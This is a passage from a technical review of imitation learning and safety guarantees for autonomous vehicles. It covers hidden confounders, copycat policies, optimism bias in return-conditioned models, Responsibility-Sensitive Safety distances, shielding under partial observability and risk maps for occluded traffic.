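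Zhang and colleagues use a harsher version, in which the right action depends on both the visible scene and the light, each of which has two equally likely values. The driver sees both and always earns 1. A clone that reproduces how often the driver took each action in each visible scene earns 0.5 on average, the same as choosing by coin toss. More footage would not help, because the clone already matches those frequencies exactly.

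In real traffic there are other clues, such as the car in front slowing down soon afterwards. An imitator can learn to respond to that, but it will respond later than the recorded driver did. At 30 m/s, it travels another 15 metres during a half-second delay.

The missing cause can also be a fact about the road. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023), the recordings leave out the speed limit, so the imitator learns an average of the speeds drivers chose. If half the recordings came from roads with a limit of 60 km/h and half from similar-looking roads with a limit of 120 km/h, the imitator would drive at about 90 km/h on both.

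### When copying still works

An imitator does not need to see everything the driver saw. Zhang and colleagues proved exactly when it can match the driver's results, given a causal diagram, which is a chart of what influences what. There must be a set of facts, all visible to the imitator before it acts, that accounts for every link between the driver's action and the result apart from the effect of the action itself. In symbols, with $X$ for the action, $Y$ for the result and $Z$ for the chosen facts, the condition is

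$$Y \perp X \mid Z \quad \text{after deleting every arrow that leaves } X$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". If such a set exists, the imitator only has to copy how the driver acted given those facts. If there is none, the diagram alone cannot guarantee a match, although the recorded frequencies sometimes allow one anyway.

A tail light violates the condition because it influences both the driver's braking and whether braking was the right choice. A song on the radio that makes the driver speed up does not, because it affects the result only through the driver's action. An imitator that speeds up equally often will therefore do equally well on average. Like the tail light, another driver's intention to yield is a harmful omission whenever the recorded driver could sense it but the log does not reveal it.

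The condition also implies that an imitator can do worse by using more of the available information. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a highway experiment based on drone recordings, where the imitator's inputs also included whether a car on the left was braking. Hidden weather affected both that car's braking and the outcome, but not the recorded driver's speed. An imitator that used the left car's braking therefore made its own speed depend on the weather.

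Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of each imitator's results and that of the driver's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 for the imitator that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for the one that used every visible fact. The researchers had altered the highway data to fit their diagram, and in the altered data the tail light no longer affected the result directly. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing the right inputs, but the imitator recovered no information about the missing light.

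Designers need a correct causal diagram to apply the condition. Whether a hidden fact matters can also vary with the situation. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that in heavy traffic the speed limit stops influencing drivers, so an imitator can copy them there without knowing the limit. At a merge, though, heavy traffic probably makes the problem of hidden facts worse, because gaps are small and other drivers' intentions matter more.

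### The car horn and decisions in sequence

Driverless cars typically have cameras and laser sensors but don't use sound, whereas the people they imitate can hear horns. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who looks ahead and relies on horns to learn about cars behind and to the side. An imitator with cameras on all sides can see why the other drivers honked, so it can match the driver perfectly without hearing anything. Without the side cameras, no policy in this example does better than a coin toss.

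Driving involves a series of decisions, and a mistake in one can carry over to the next. In the worked merge example, where 70% of drivers yield, suppose the recorded drivers could tell by eye contact whether the other driver would yield. They sped up and merged if the other driver was going to yield, and slowed down and gave up the merge otherwise, so every recorded driver who sped up merged safely.

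An imitator that cannot observe eye contact speeds up at random in 70% of attempts. In the recordings, speeding up was always followed by a safe merge, so the imitator merges whenever it speeds up. A human driver's decision to speed up was evidence that the other driver would yield, but the policy treats its own random acceleration as if it were the same evidence. Unless the other driver's movements lead it to abandon the merge, it crashes in 21% of attempts, no better than a memoryless student copying a teacher with full-state access.

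Kumor and colleagues extend the condition for successful imitation to sequences by working backwards from the last decision. At each step they check whether the imitator can match the driver, assuming that the imitator also makes all the later decisions. Sometimes a later action makes an earlier mistake harmless. For example, a driver might choose an approach speed after hearing a horn, and then choose a final speed by looking at the gap. The imitator may get the approach speed wrong, but if only the final speed affects the result, it can still match the driver by basing the final speed on the gap rather than on its own approach speed, which may be wrong.

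These examples are worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also generated 10,000 random causal models for each of several diagrams. In a two-step diagram where the later action could correct the earlier one, the average gap between imitator and expert was 0.26% when the imitator used everything it could observe and 0.04% when it used the right inputs. A missing cause may therefore do little harm on average, except where a single mistake means a crash.

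### Copying one's own last action

Adding a history of observations can make a policy learned by imitation drive worse, even though past movements contain evidence about hidden causes. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain this with a car waiting at a red light. The driver repeats the previous action at every moment except when the light turns green, so a policy that ignores the light and always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake in the whole recording. When that policy controls the car, it never starts moving, because its own previous action was to stay still.

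Suppose a recording has ten readings a second and contains 30 seconds of waiting followed by 10 seconds of driving. Repeating the last action is wrong once in 400 readings, or 0.25% of the time. A policy that watches the light but misreads it in 1% of readings makes four mistakes. Training prefers the policy that never looks at the light. In general, Wen and colleagues argue, training favours copying when

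$$\text{error of the best-driving policy} > \text{share of moments when the action changes}$$

with both errors measured on the recordings. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives two conditions for a policy to learn to copy past actions. The driver's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the policy must be able to recover past actions from its observations. Two successive camera images are often enough to recover them, so leaving past actions out of the input doesn't prevent copying.

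Wen and colleagues measured the effect in the CARLA simulator, using the most crowded setting of a standard test. The recorded driver was a program with access to the simulator's state. They trained three policies for each method and ran each one three times through 100 test drives. The table gives the share of drives completed successfully:

| Input to the policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
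|---|---|---|
| Latest image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Latest image and six earlier ones | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Same history, extra weight on changes of action | 43.4% | 36.8% |

With the car's speed in the input, adding history lowered the success rate by almost ten percentage points. The results for the policy that saw only the latest image had a standard deviation of nearly nine points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The pattern of errors on recordings held back from training is more convincing. The policy with history predicted the driver's actions better at ordinary moments but worse when the action changed.

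When Wen and colleagues withheld the car's speed from the policy, giving it earlier images helped, because it needed several images to work out how fast the car was moving. It still performed much worse than a policy with better training and the same images.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. When its prediction is poor, something other than the driver's past actions must have prompted the action, so they give those moments more weight when training the driving policy. This restored the performance lost by adding history, but the policy did not clearly outperform one that sees only the latest image. The researchers think memory offered little benefit because the recordings came mostly from light traffic.

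A driver's decision to let someone in is also a rare change of action, so the same weighting should help a policy learn to yield. But if the cause is missing from the log, the weighting could do harm by emphasizing actions that nothing in the input explains. Wen and colleagues mention a similar danger when recordings contain wrongly labelled actions.

In the merging experiment of Kamran and colleagues, a few seconds of history improved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the results above, because that policy generated its own history during training and was penalized if it drove badly. An imitation policy trains on another driver's history and doesn't encounter the history its own driving produces until it is on the road.

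### Hidden causes that the driver saw or did not see

Drivers react to some things that the log lacks, but other things disturb their driving without their noticing. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat both at once. They write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

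Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded state, and $u^o_t$ is something the expert saw but the log didn't record, such as a tail light. The last term, $u^\varepsilon_t$, is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, such as a gust of wind. A gust might push a car sideways and jerk its steering wheel at the same time, and an ordinary imitator could mistake the jerk for the driver's response to the new position.

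History helps to infer $u^o_t$, but recent history is also contaminated by the disturbance. Shao and colleagues therefore use older history, from before the current disturbance began, to separate the two. If disturbances $k$ steps apart are independent, the right policy $\pi_h$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to now and $h_{t-k}$ the history up to $k$ steps ago. In other words, the policy's remaining errors must be unpredictable from the older history. The algorithm trains one model to generate plausible recent histories and actions from the older history, then trains the policy on what that model generates. This breaks the false link, because the generated histories do not contain the particular gust that disturbed the recorded action.

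Some loss remains however well the policy trains. Shao and colleagues prove that, over $T$ steps, the shortfall from the expert's total reward is at most

$$T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

The first term combines the training error $\varepsilon$, a quantity $\nu$ that is larger when older history is less informative, and a quantity $c$ that depends on the disturbance. The second term, $\delta$, measures how much of what the expert saw cannot be inferred from history. It would be large at a merge where the other driver has not yet done anything informative. The method would also aim for the average of the expert's possible actions, which may be worse than either merging or giving up.

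The method beat the alternatives on a simulated ticket-pricing task and on three simulated robots that had to match a hidden, changing target speed. Its advantage shrank as disturbances lasted longer. When they lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, it did about as well as a method that did not infer what the expert saw. Shao and colleagues did not test it on driving. It also requires that disturbances simply add to the action and that their maximum duration be known, which designers generally can't verify from the data.

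### Choosing actions by their best recorded outcome

If the log includes rewards, a policy can be trained to outperform the recorded drivers by favouring actions that accompanied good outcomes. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that some methods that do this fail to distinguish good decisions from lucky outcomes (*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*).

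One such method, Decision Transformer, trains a network to predict each action from the past and from the total reward that followed. When the network drives, the designer specifies a high total, and the network outputs the action that most often occurred with that total in the recordings. Another method, Trajectory Transformer, predicts whole sequences of actions and events and searches for those with the highest reward.

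Villaflor and colleagues show the flaw with five states. From the starting state, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other leads to 6 or 4 with equal probability. The first action is worth 0 on average and the second 5. Suppose the log contains both actions equally often. If the designer asks for 10, the highest reward on record, Bayes' rule gives the first action a probability of

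$$\Pr(a_1 \mid R=10) = \frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5 + 0.5\times 0} = 1$$

The method always picks the first action because the second has never produced a 10. Trajectory Transformer makes the same choice when it finds the sequence that ends in 10. Villaflor and colleagues call this optimism bias.

In the worked merge example, the car receives a reward of 10 only when it merges and the other driver yields. A policy conditioned on a reward of 10 therefore always merges, like the planner that assumes everyone will yield. It would do so even if only one recorded driver in a hundred had yielded, because merging would still be the only action that ever produced a 10.

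Unlike the problem of the missing tail light, this one can arise even when the car observes the complete state, as the five-state example shows, because that example is an ordinary MDP. A better sensor would help only if it revealed the outcome in advance. An unknown intention has the same effect as chance on a car that must decide before the intention becomes clear.

The remedy is to train one model of the car's possible plans and a separate model of how the world might respond. Each model has a small set of codes, which might correspond to following closely or hanging back for the car, and to turning or going straight for another driver. With at most 16 codes each, the program can simulate all 256 combinations. It then chooses

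$$\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij}$$

where $\hat R_{ij}$ is the predicted total reward of plan $i$ under response $j$. It finds the worst response to each plan, picks the plan whose worst case is best, carries out its first action and starts again. In the five-state example, the worst cases are −10 and 4, so it picks the second action.

Villaflor and colleagues first tested the methods on a car following another that brakes hard in half of all runs and speeds away in the rest, with no warning of which. They then used two sets of CARLA routes, one in an unfamiliar town and a harder one that included lane changes. Every result averages three training runs:

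| Method | Braking task, success | New town, success | Harder routes, score | Harder routes, collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 | 1.9 |
| Behavioural cloning | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 | 4.6 |
| Decision Transformer, best reward on record | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 | 3.2 |
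| Implicit Q-learning | not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 | 2.1 |

In the braking task, Decision Transformer crashed every time the vehicle ahead braked if the designer set the target reward to the highest on record. The separate models never crashed and earned an average reward of 78.5, nearly equal to that of the best controller in the log. Cloning also never crashed, but it drove more cautiously and earned 58.0.

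The CARLA results support the remedy less clearly. Implicit Q-learning, which learns value estimates from the log, did best in the new town. On the harder routes, a hand-tuned Decision Transformer scored slightly higher than the separate models, and even the optimistic Decision Transformer had slightly fewer collisions than they did. But hand-tuning requires trial drives or knowledge of the test conditions, and Villaflor and colleagues found the best target quite arbitrary.

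Planning for the worst case also ignores probabilities. If the world model includes refusal among its codes, the planner treats a 1% chance of refusal the same as a 50% chance. In the worked merge, the worst result of merging is −100, so the car would always give up unless the world model stopped predicting refusal altogether after the other driver eased off. If the model left refusal out from the start, the planning would be as optimistic as before.

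### Tests on current driving models

Larger logs and newer networks have not removed the copying problem. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested an imitation model trained on about 487,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data. They kept the first second of each scene but gave the car new destinations, so that it might have to turn where the recorded driver went straight. The share of runs in which the car reached its destination fell from 51% to 21%.

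Part of that drop occurs because the model by default follows its most probable path, whatever the destination. When the researchers had it follow whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the goal, it completed 31%. The new routes may also be harder. Adding reinforcement learning raised completion to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% of runs, and runs in which the car left the road rose from 9% to 27%.

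The red-light problem also persists. *DriveMA* (2026) warns that a planner starting from rest at a green light can easily learn to predict that it will stay still. Its model first outputs a manoeuvre, such as "accelerate", and then plans a path. It moved off correctly in the three cases shown. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) processes the scene and the car's motion separately to make it harder for the planner to rely on motion alone.

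Benchmark scores can hide such shortcuts. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's view of current traffic with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same place, but still gave it its initial speed, acceleration and route command. On the NAVSIMv1 benchmark, this planner scored 91.1 out of 100, against 93.7 for the same planner with cameras. It often stopped correctly at red lights it could not see, because the car was already braking when the test began and each test lasted only four seconds. It also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense. Scores fell much further on two benchmarks in which the planner had to keep responding to what happened next.

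*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a current model, Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. On 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the model's planned speed and distance about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it, even though a simple decoder could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. The model's written reasoning also had little effect on its plans. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the model called for a stop in 99% of its explanations, up from 10%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) likewise found that giving the model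 contradictory reasons barely changed its path, although in those tests both vision and past motion influenced the plan.

Letting the model replan as it approached did not solve the problem. In 24 simulated scenes where a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. This failure rarely appears in ordinary logs, because human drivers usually avoid situations where they must brake for a stationary obstacle.

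Cercola and colleagues then added a penalty for entering the obstacle's space while the model generated its path, without retraining the model. With the obstacle's exact position, the penalty cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions in the 24 braking scenes from 13 to none. At new sites, it worked almost as well with a position estimated from the model's internal activity. The correction was possible because the cause was in the model's input, whereas an imitator trained without tail lights has no such internal signal to recover.

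## Safety rules and guarantees when intentions are hidden

A policy that drives well on average can still make a fatal mistake in a rare situation. Engineers therefore often add fixed rules that decide which of the policy's proposed actions the car may carry out. Some of these rules come with mathematical proofs of safety, but every proof assumes something about how other drivers will behave.

### Why a large crash penalty is not enough

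Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a crash lowers the objective only by its penalty times its probability. Suppose a completed merge earns a reward of 1. A careful policy completes 80% of merges and never crashes, while a reckless one completes 90% and crashes once in 10,000 attempts. The reckless policy has the higher average reward unless the crash penalty exceeds 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in a 2016 paper that, for this reason, the penalty $r$ must far exceed $1/p$ to keep the probability of a crash below $p$.

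A penalty that large makes learning very noisy, because the variance of the total reward is roughly $pr^2$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash and $r$ is the penalty. With a penalty of 2,000, the careful policy is now better, averaging 0.8 to the reckless policy's 0.7. But the reckless policy's reward has a standard deviation of about 20, so a learner would need well over 100,000 attempts to detect the difference reliably. In nine out of ten batches of 1,000 attempts, the reckless policy doesn't crash at all and looks like the better choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a crash rate of one in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower than the rate in this example.

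Road testing has the same problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at about one per million hours, and they expect society to demand that driverless cars be a thousand times safer. Confirming that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. They also doubt that simulation can replace those miles, because a simulator that accurately predicts one policy's crash rate may miss the crashes of a new policy whose odd movements confuse human drivers.

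### A learned proposal and fixed limits

The 2016 paper splits the policy into a learned part and a conventional planner. The learned part outputs "Desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for each nearby car, which can be "give way", "take way" or "offset" (keep clear). Giving way, for example, means reaching the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other car. The planner scores possible paths over the next second by how well they match the Desires, and picks the best one that stays on the road and doesn't come too close to another car. Because the planner rejects dangerous paths regardless of their reward, the learned part no longer needs an enormous crash penalty.

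However, the planner only checks how close its path comes to the path it predicts for the other car. If it predicts that the driver behind the gap will slow down and the driver speeds up instead, it can approve a path that meets every constraint and still leads to a crash. The split solves the problem that rare crashes pose for learning, but the planner still has to predict the other driver's intention.

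### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model in the 2017 paper, replaces the predicted path with limits on what another driver might do. Its simplest rule is for one car following another in the same lane. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

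or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time, and afterwards it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The first three terms give the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the front car could stop.

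Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 1 second to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 31 metres before braking and 128 metres while braking. The front car can stop in about 56 metres, so the required distance between them is about 103 metres. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², about 39 metres is enough.

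The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. Before any collision, the distance must drop below $d_{\min}$. When it does, the rear car begins the required response, which is sufficient by the definition of $d_{\min}$. The rear car therefore either regains a safe distance or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states this result as a formal theorem, along with one for cars driving towards each other.

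The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. In the example with a gap of 103 metres, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car does the worst that the rule allows, it hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s. The rear car can't determine how strong the front car's brakes are. Assuming a higher limit covers more cases but requires a larger gap. With no limit, the rear car must treat the front car as stationary and keep 159 metres away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

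### When the car behind belongs to someone else

When a driverless car follows another car, it controls its own response time and braking. After a merge, the driverless car is in front, so the response time and braking in the formula are those of the driver behind. RSS allows a car without priority to merge if the driver on the main road could still stop in time, assuming that driver responds within $\rho$ seconds and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

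At 5 m/s, with the same values and the driver behind braking at 4 m/s², the formula requires about 10.6 metres between the merged car and the driver behind. In the dense traffic that Bouton and colleagues simulated, some gaps were under 2 metres in total, so the ramp car would have to wait for someone to make room. Even 10.6 metres would be too short if the merged car had to brake hard while the driver behind was looking at a phone. If that driver continued at a steady 5 m/s for three seconds before braking, the gap would need to be about 16.6 metres.

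A driver who intends to close the gap violates the assumptions in another way, by continuing to accelerate when RSS requires braking. Under RSS, that driver is responsible, but the crash still happens. The theorem guarantees that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. When some drivers don't, it guarantees only that a car that follows the rules isn't to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no stronger guarantee is possible, since a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer likewise call safety against every possible action by other drivers "clearly unattainable" in many cases.

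RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. To plan how to avoid it, the car also guesses the other driver's intention, assuming that the driver will keep the same acceleration, or stop if already braking.

Designers can instead base a merge rule on the assumption that the driver behind will not cooperate. Kamran and colleagues assume that the nearest driver behind the conflict zone will accelerate at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s. Their car merges only if it can leave the zone half a second before that driver could arrive, and otherwise it plans to stop short of the zone. There were no collisions in their tests, but the simulated drivers never accelerated harder than 2 m/s². In the fastest traffic, about half of the drivers had target speeds above the assumed limit of 15 m/s.

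### Allowing for everything and never moving

A car that allows for every possible intention may never find an action it can prove safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car waiting to join a main road that a building partly hides. However far the car can see, another car might be just out of sight and travelling fast enough to make the merge unsafe, so the waiting car can never merge unless it assumes a limit on the hidden car's speed. They also reject the rule that a driverless car must never make anyone else slow down. A car following that rule could change lanes only into gaps large enough that nobody else had to react, and it would block traffic.

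Learned policies can also freeze, as Bouton and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found in simulated traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case in a grid world where an agent had to get past patrolling robots. The agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots couldn't reach, and scored an average of −100 when the best possible score was 991.

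Kamran and colleagues showed experimentally that some of this caution is unnecessary. They compared their learned policy with a defensive planner that obeyed the same safety constraints but always slowed down early when no gap was safe yet. In slower traffic where 70% of drivers cooperated, the defensive planner took 12.2 seconds on average and the learned policy took 9.4. When only 10% cooperated, the times were 14.7 and 13.3 seconds. Recognising cooperative drivers therefore saved time without weakening the constraints, and it saved more time when more drivers cooperated.

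Extreme caution isn't always safe either. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that a car can create danger by driving much more cautiously than people do.

### The standard on foreseeable behaviour

Someone has to decide which behaviour a car must allow for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in their formula. IEEE 2846, a standard from an international engineering association (IEEE, 2022), lists a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving.

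As an example, IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) asks whether a driver should expect a pedestrian near the road to jump into it at any moment, or should rely on experience to judge what is foreseeable.

The 2022 standard is still active, with a 2025 amendment. IEEE (2024) reported that the draft amendment would cover more scenarios and more types of road user. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a scene develops and check them. IEEE warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive assumptions about other road users in several driving scenarios, and expressed them as limits on those users' motion.

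Limits of this kind make a proof possible, but the car can't tell from them whether a particular driver will yield. A driver who eases off and one who closes the gap can both stay within the same limits on acceleration and braking. To treat them differently, the car needs evidence about the individual driver.

### Limits that depend on a belief

Some designers let the safety rule depend on how likely a danger is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) applies this approach to left turns at a junction without signs. The system predicts where every other car will be if it holds its speed, and adds a margin around each predicted position that grows for times further ahead. It blocks any action that would bring the driverless car within one of these margins. The learned policy chooses from the remaining actions, which may include waiting or moving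 off at one of three accelerations. Policies trained this way had no collisions in simulation, and the researchers also tried the approach on a real car in California.

The guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The chance of a value falling more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean is at most $1/k^2$. Isele and colleagues halve this, because a car that is farther away than predicted poses no danger. (The halving is valid if errors in both directions are equally likely.)

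Isele and colleagues give an example in which another car's position has a standard deviation of 5 metres around the prediction. The driver's deliberate control contributes a standard deviation of 4 metres and random noise contributes 3, which combine to 5 because variances add. The safety margin is 15 metres. They assume that drivers protect themselves, so the driver moves 8 metres away from danger, and noise would have to move the car 23 metres to cross the margin. That is more than seven standard deviations of the noise, so the chance of crossing is below 1%. If the driver instead moves 8 metres closer, only 7 metres remain and the upper bound on that chance rises to about 9%. The guarantee therefore depends on the driver's intention, even when the margin and the measurements are the same.

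The inequality is also too weak for very small risks. Reducing the limit to one in a billion would require a margin of about 22,000 standard deviations, or 67 kilometres in this example. Six standard deviations would be enough if the errors followed a bell curve, but Isele and colleagues point out that the largest error along a path doesn't follow one.

A rule can also use the car's belief about the driver's intention directly. In the worked merge, suppose the car may merge only when its belief that the driver will yield is at least 99%. The belief starts at 70%, and each response to a nudge matches the driver's intention 90% of the time. After two yielding responses the belief is 99.5%, so the car may merge, and about 0.5% of such merges end in a crash.

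The rule limits the risk that the car calculates, which matches the real risk only if the car's assumed driver mix and its model of drivers' responses are right. If either is wrong, the car still calculates 99.5%. On a road where only 30% of drivers yield, 2.8% of these merges end in a crash. If the driver mix is right but 30% of refusing drivers ease off at first, instead of 10%, then 4.5% of merges end in a crash.

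### Shields when the state is only estimated

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the car carries them out. For an MDP, the designer can calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proves an upper limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state when the shield has access to the true state. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and never reaches one where the shield blocks every action. The paper describes the second assumption as reasonable for systems that can stop operating or return control to a person, but a driverless car halfway into a lane may not be able to do either safely.

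The theorem no longer applies if the shield receives only an estimate of the state. In the worked merge, a shield that saw intentions would allow merging only in front of yielding drivers, and the car would never crash. If the shield instead receives the most likely intention, it assumes that every driver yields, because 70% do. It then lets the car merge every time, and 30% of attempts end in a crash. The original proof is still correct, but it is about a car that can see intentions. (Old readings can cause a similar failure, as with the safety controller of Tabrizian and colleagues, which worked less well under delay.)

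Carr and colleagues restore the guarantee by keeping track of every state that is still possible, however unlikely. Their shield permits an action only if, whichever of these states is the true one, the agent can still avoid every unsafe state and eventually reach its goal. This requires a list of everything that could happen next, but no probabilities. They tested it on six grid-world tasks with 5,000 training episodes. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the tasks:

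| Method | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents without a shield still made unsafe choices when given the list of possible states. The list describes where the agent might be now, but not which actions will lead to trouble later. In one task, the shield blocked two moves and the agent scanned its surroundings instead, which reduced the number of possible states. A car that edges over before merging gathers information in a similar way.

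This shield doesn't use probabilities, so a wrong estimate of the driver mix doesn't affect it, but it also can't use evidence that is strong but inconclusive. In the worked merge, some drivers who refuse to yield also ease off, so easing off never rules out refusal, however many times the car observes it. Even at a 99.9% belief that the driver will yield, the shield would keep the car on the ramp until it had conclusive evidence, such as a gap too long for the driver behind to close in time.

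The guarantee also depends on the list of possible events. Carr and colleagues write that the same hard guarantee is generally impossible if the list leaves out something that can happen. A shield that only avoids danger remains safe if the list includes events that never happen, but it can block more actions than necessary.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities but allow for errors in them. They start with a shield for a fully visible state and use labelled data to estimate how often the sensors report each observation in each state. Since the data are limited, they calculate a range for each of these rates. Many beliefs may then be consistent with what the system has observed, and the new shield permits action $a$ only if

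$$\min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_s b(s)\,\chi(s,a) \ge \beta$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of consistent beliefs, and $\chi(s,a)$ is 1 if the original shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Under every belief in the set, the probability that the original shield would allow the action must be at least $\beta$.

In the worked merge, if the car knows only that responses are right between 85% and 95% of the time, then after two yielding responses its belief that the driver will yield could be anywhere from 98.7% to 99.9%. With $\beta$ at 99%, the low end of that range falls short, so the car has to nudge again and wait for a third yielding response. A car using the single estimate of 90% would already have merged.

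Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true rates lie within the estimated ranges. Those ranges remain valid when a new driving policy changes how often the car meets each kind of situation. They may become invalid if the rates themselves change, for instance if drivers in another city respond differently to a nudge.

Calculating the exact set of beliefs is impractical, so the shield uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. This preserves the guarantee but makes the shield more cautious. The method was still too slow for the largest test problems, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee. In the experiments, which included aircraft taxiing and balancing a pole but no road traffic, Scarbro and Mangal found that the shield of Carr and colleagues could be too cautious to be useful.

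Hidden intentions would be harder to handle than the sensor errors in these tests. The method requires data labelled with the true state, and traffic recordings rarely include labels for drivers' intentions. It also assumes that the designer knows exactly how the state changes over time. For a merge, that would include knowing how often drivers change their minds.

### Road users the car cannot see

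Occlusion hides a driver's position and speed as well as their intention. In RSS, the car must assume that any hidden spot might contain another road user, but it may rule out unreasonable speeds. Suppose a car merges at 5 m/s and can see 55 metres back along the main road. If the driver behind brakes at 4 m/s² and the other values are the same as earlier, a driver approaching at 15 m/s needs a gap of about 51 metres, so the merge is safe if nobody approaches faster than 15 m/s. A driver approaching at 20 m/s would need about 80 metres and could still be out of sight when the merge begins.

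Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, estimate where hidden traffic is most likely to be dangerous. Their method has four steps:

1. It places imaginary vehicles in the hidden parts of recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data.
2. A generative model gives each vehicle a path that leads it into conflict with the driverless car but mostly keeps it on the road.
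3. The program turns these paths into a map of risk, and a neural network learns to predict the risk along the car's route from the road layout and the visible area.
4. The planner adds a cost equal to the risk multiplied by the square of the car's speed, so the car slows down before it reaches a dangerous blind spot.

Jia and colleagues tested five planners on 100 recorded scenes in which a hidden road user interacted with the car. Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to collide if they continued as they were, so a longer time is safer. The last column counts readings, taken ten times a second, in which this time was under three seconds:

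| Planner | Shortest time to collision | Readings under 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | 3.59 s | 16.29 |
| Predicts their paths | 4.32 s | 14.35 |
| Limits speed by where they could reach | 4.37 s | 10.64 |
| Risk map from recorded traffic only | 4.91 s | 10.02 |
| Risk map with imaginary vehicles | 7.72 s | 5.41 |

The imaginary vehicles account for about two thirds of the increase in the shortest time to collision and about two fifths of the drop in readings below three seconds. They probably help because dangerous encounters with hidden traffic are rare in recordings. Predicting the risk takes under 7 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for driving.

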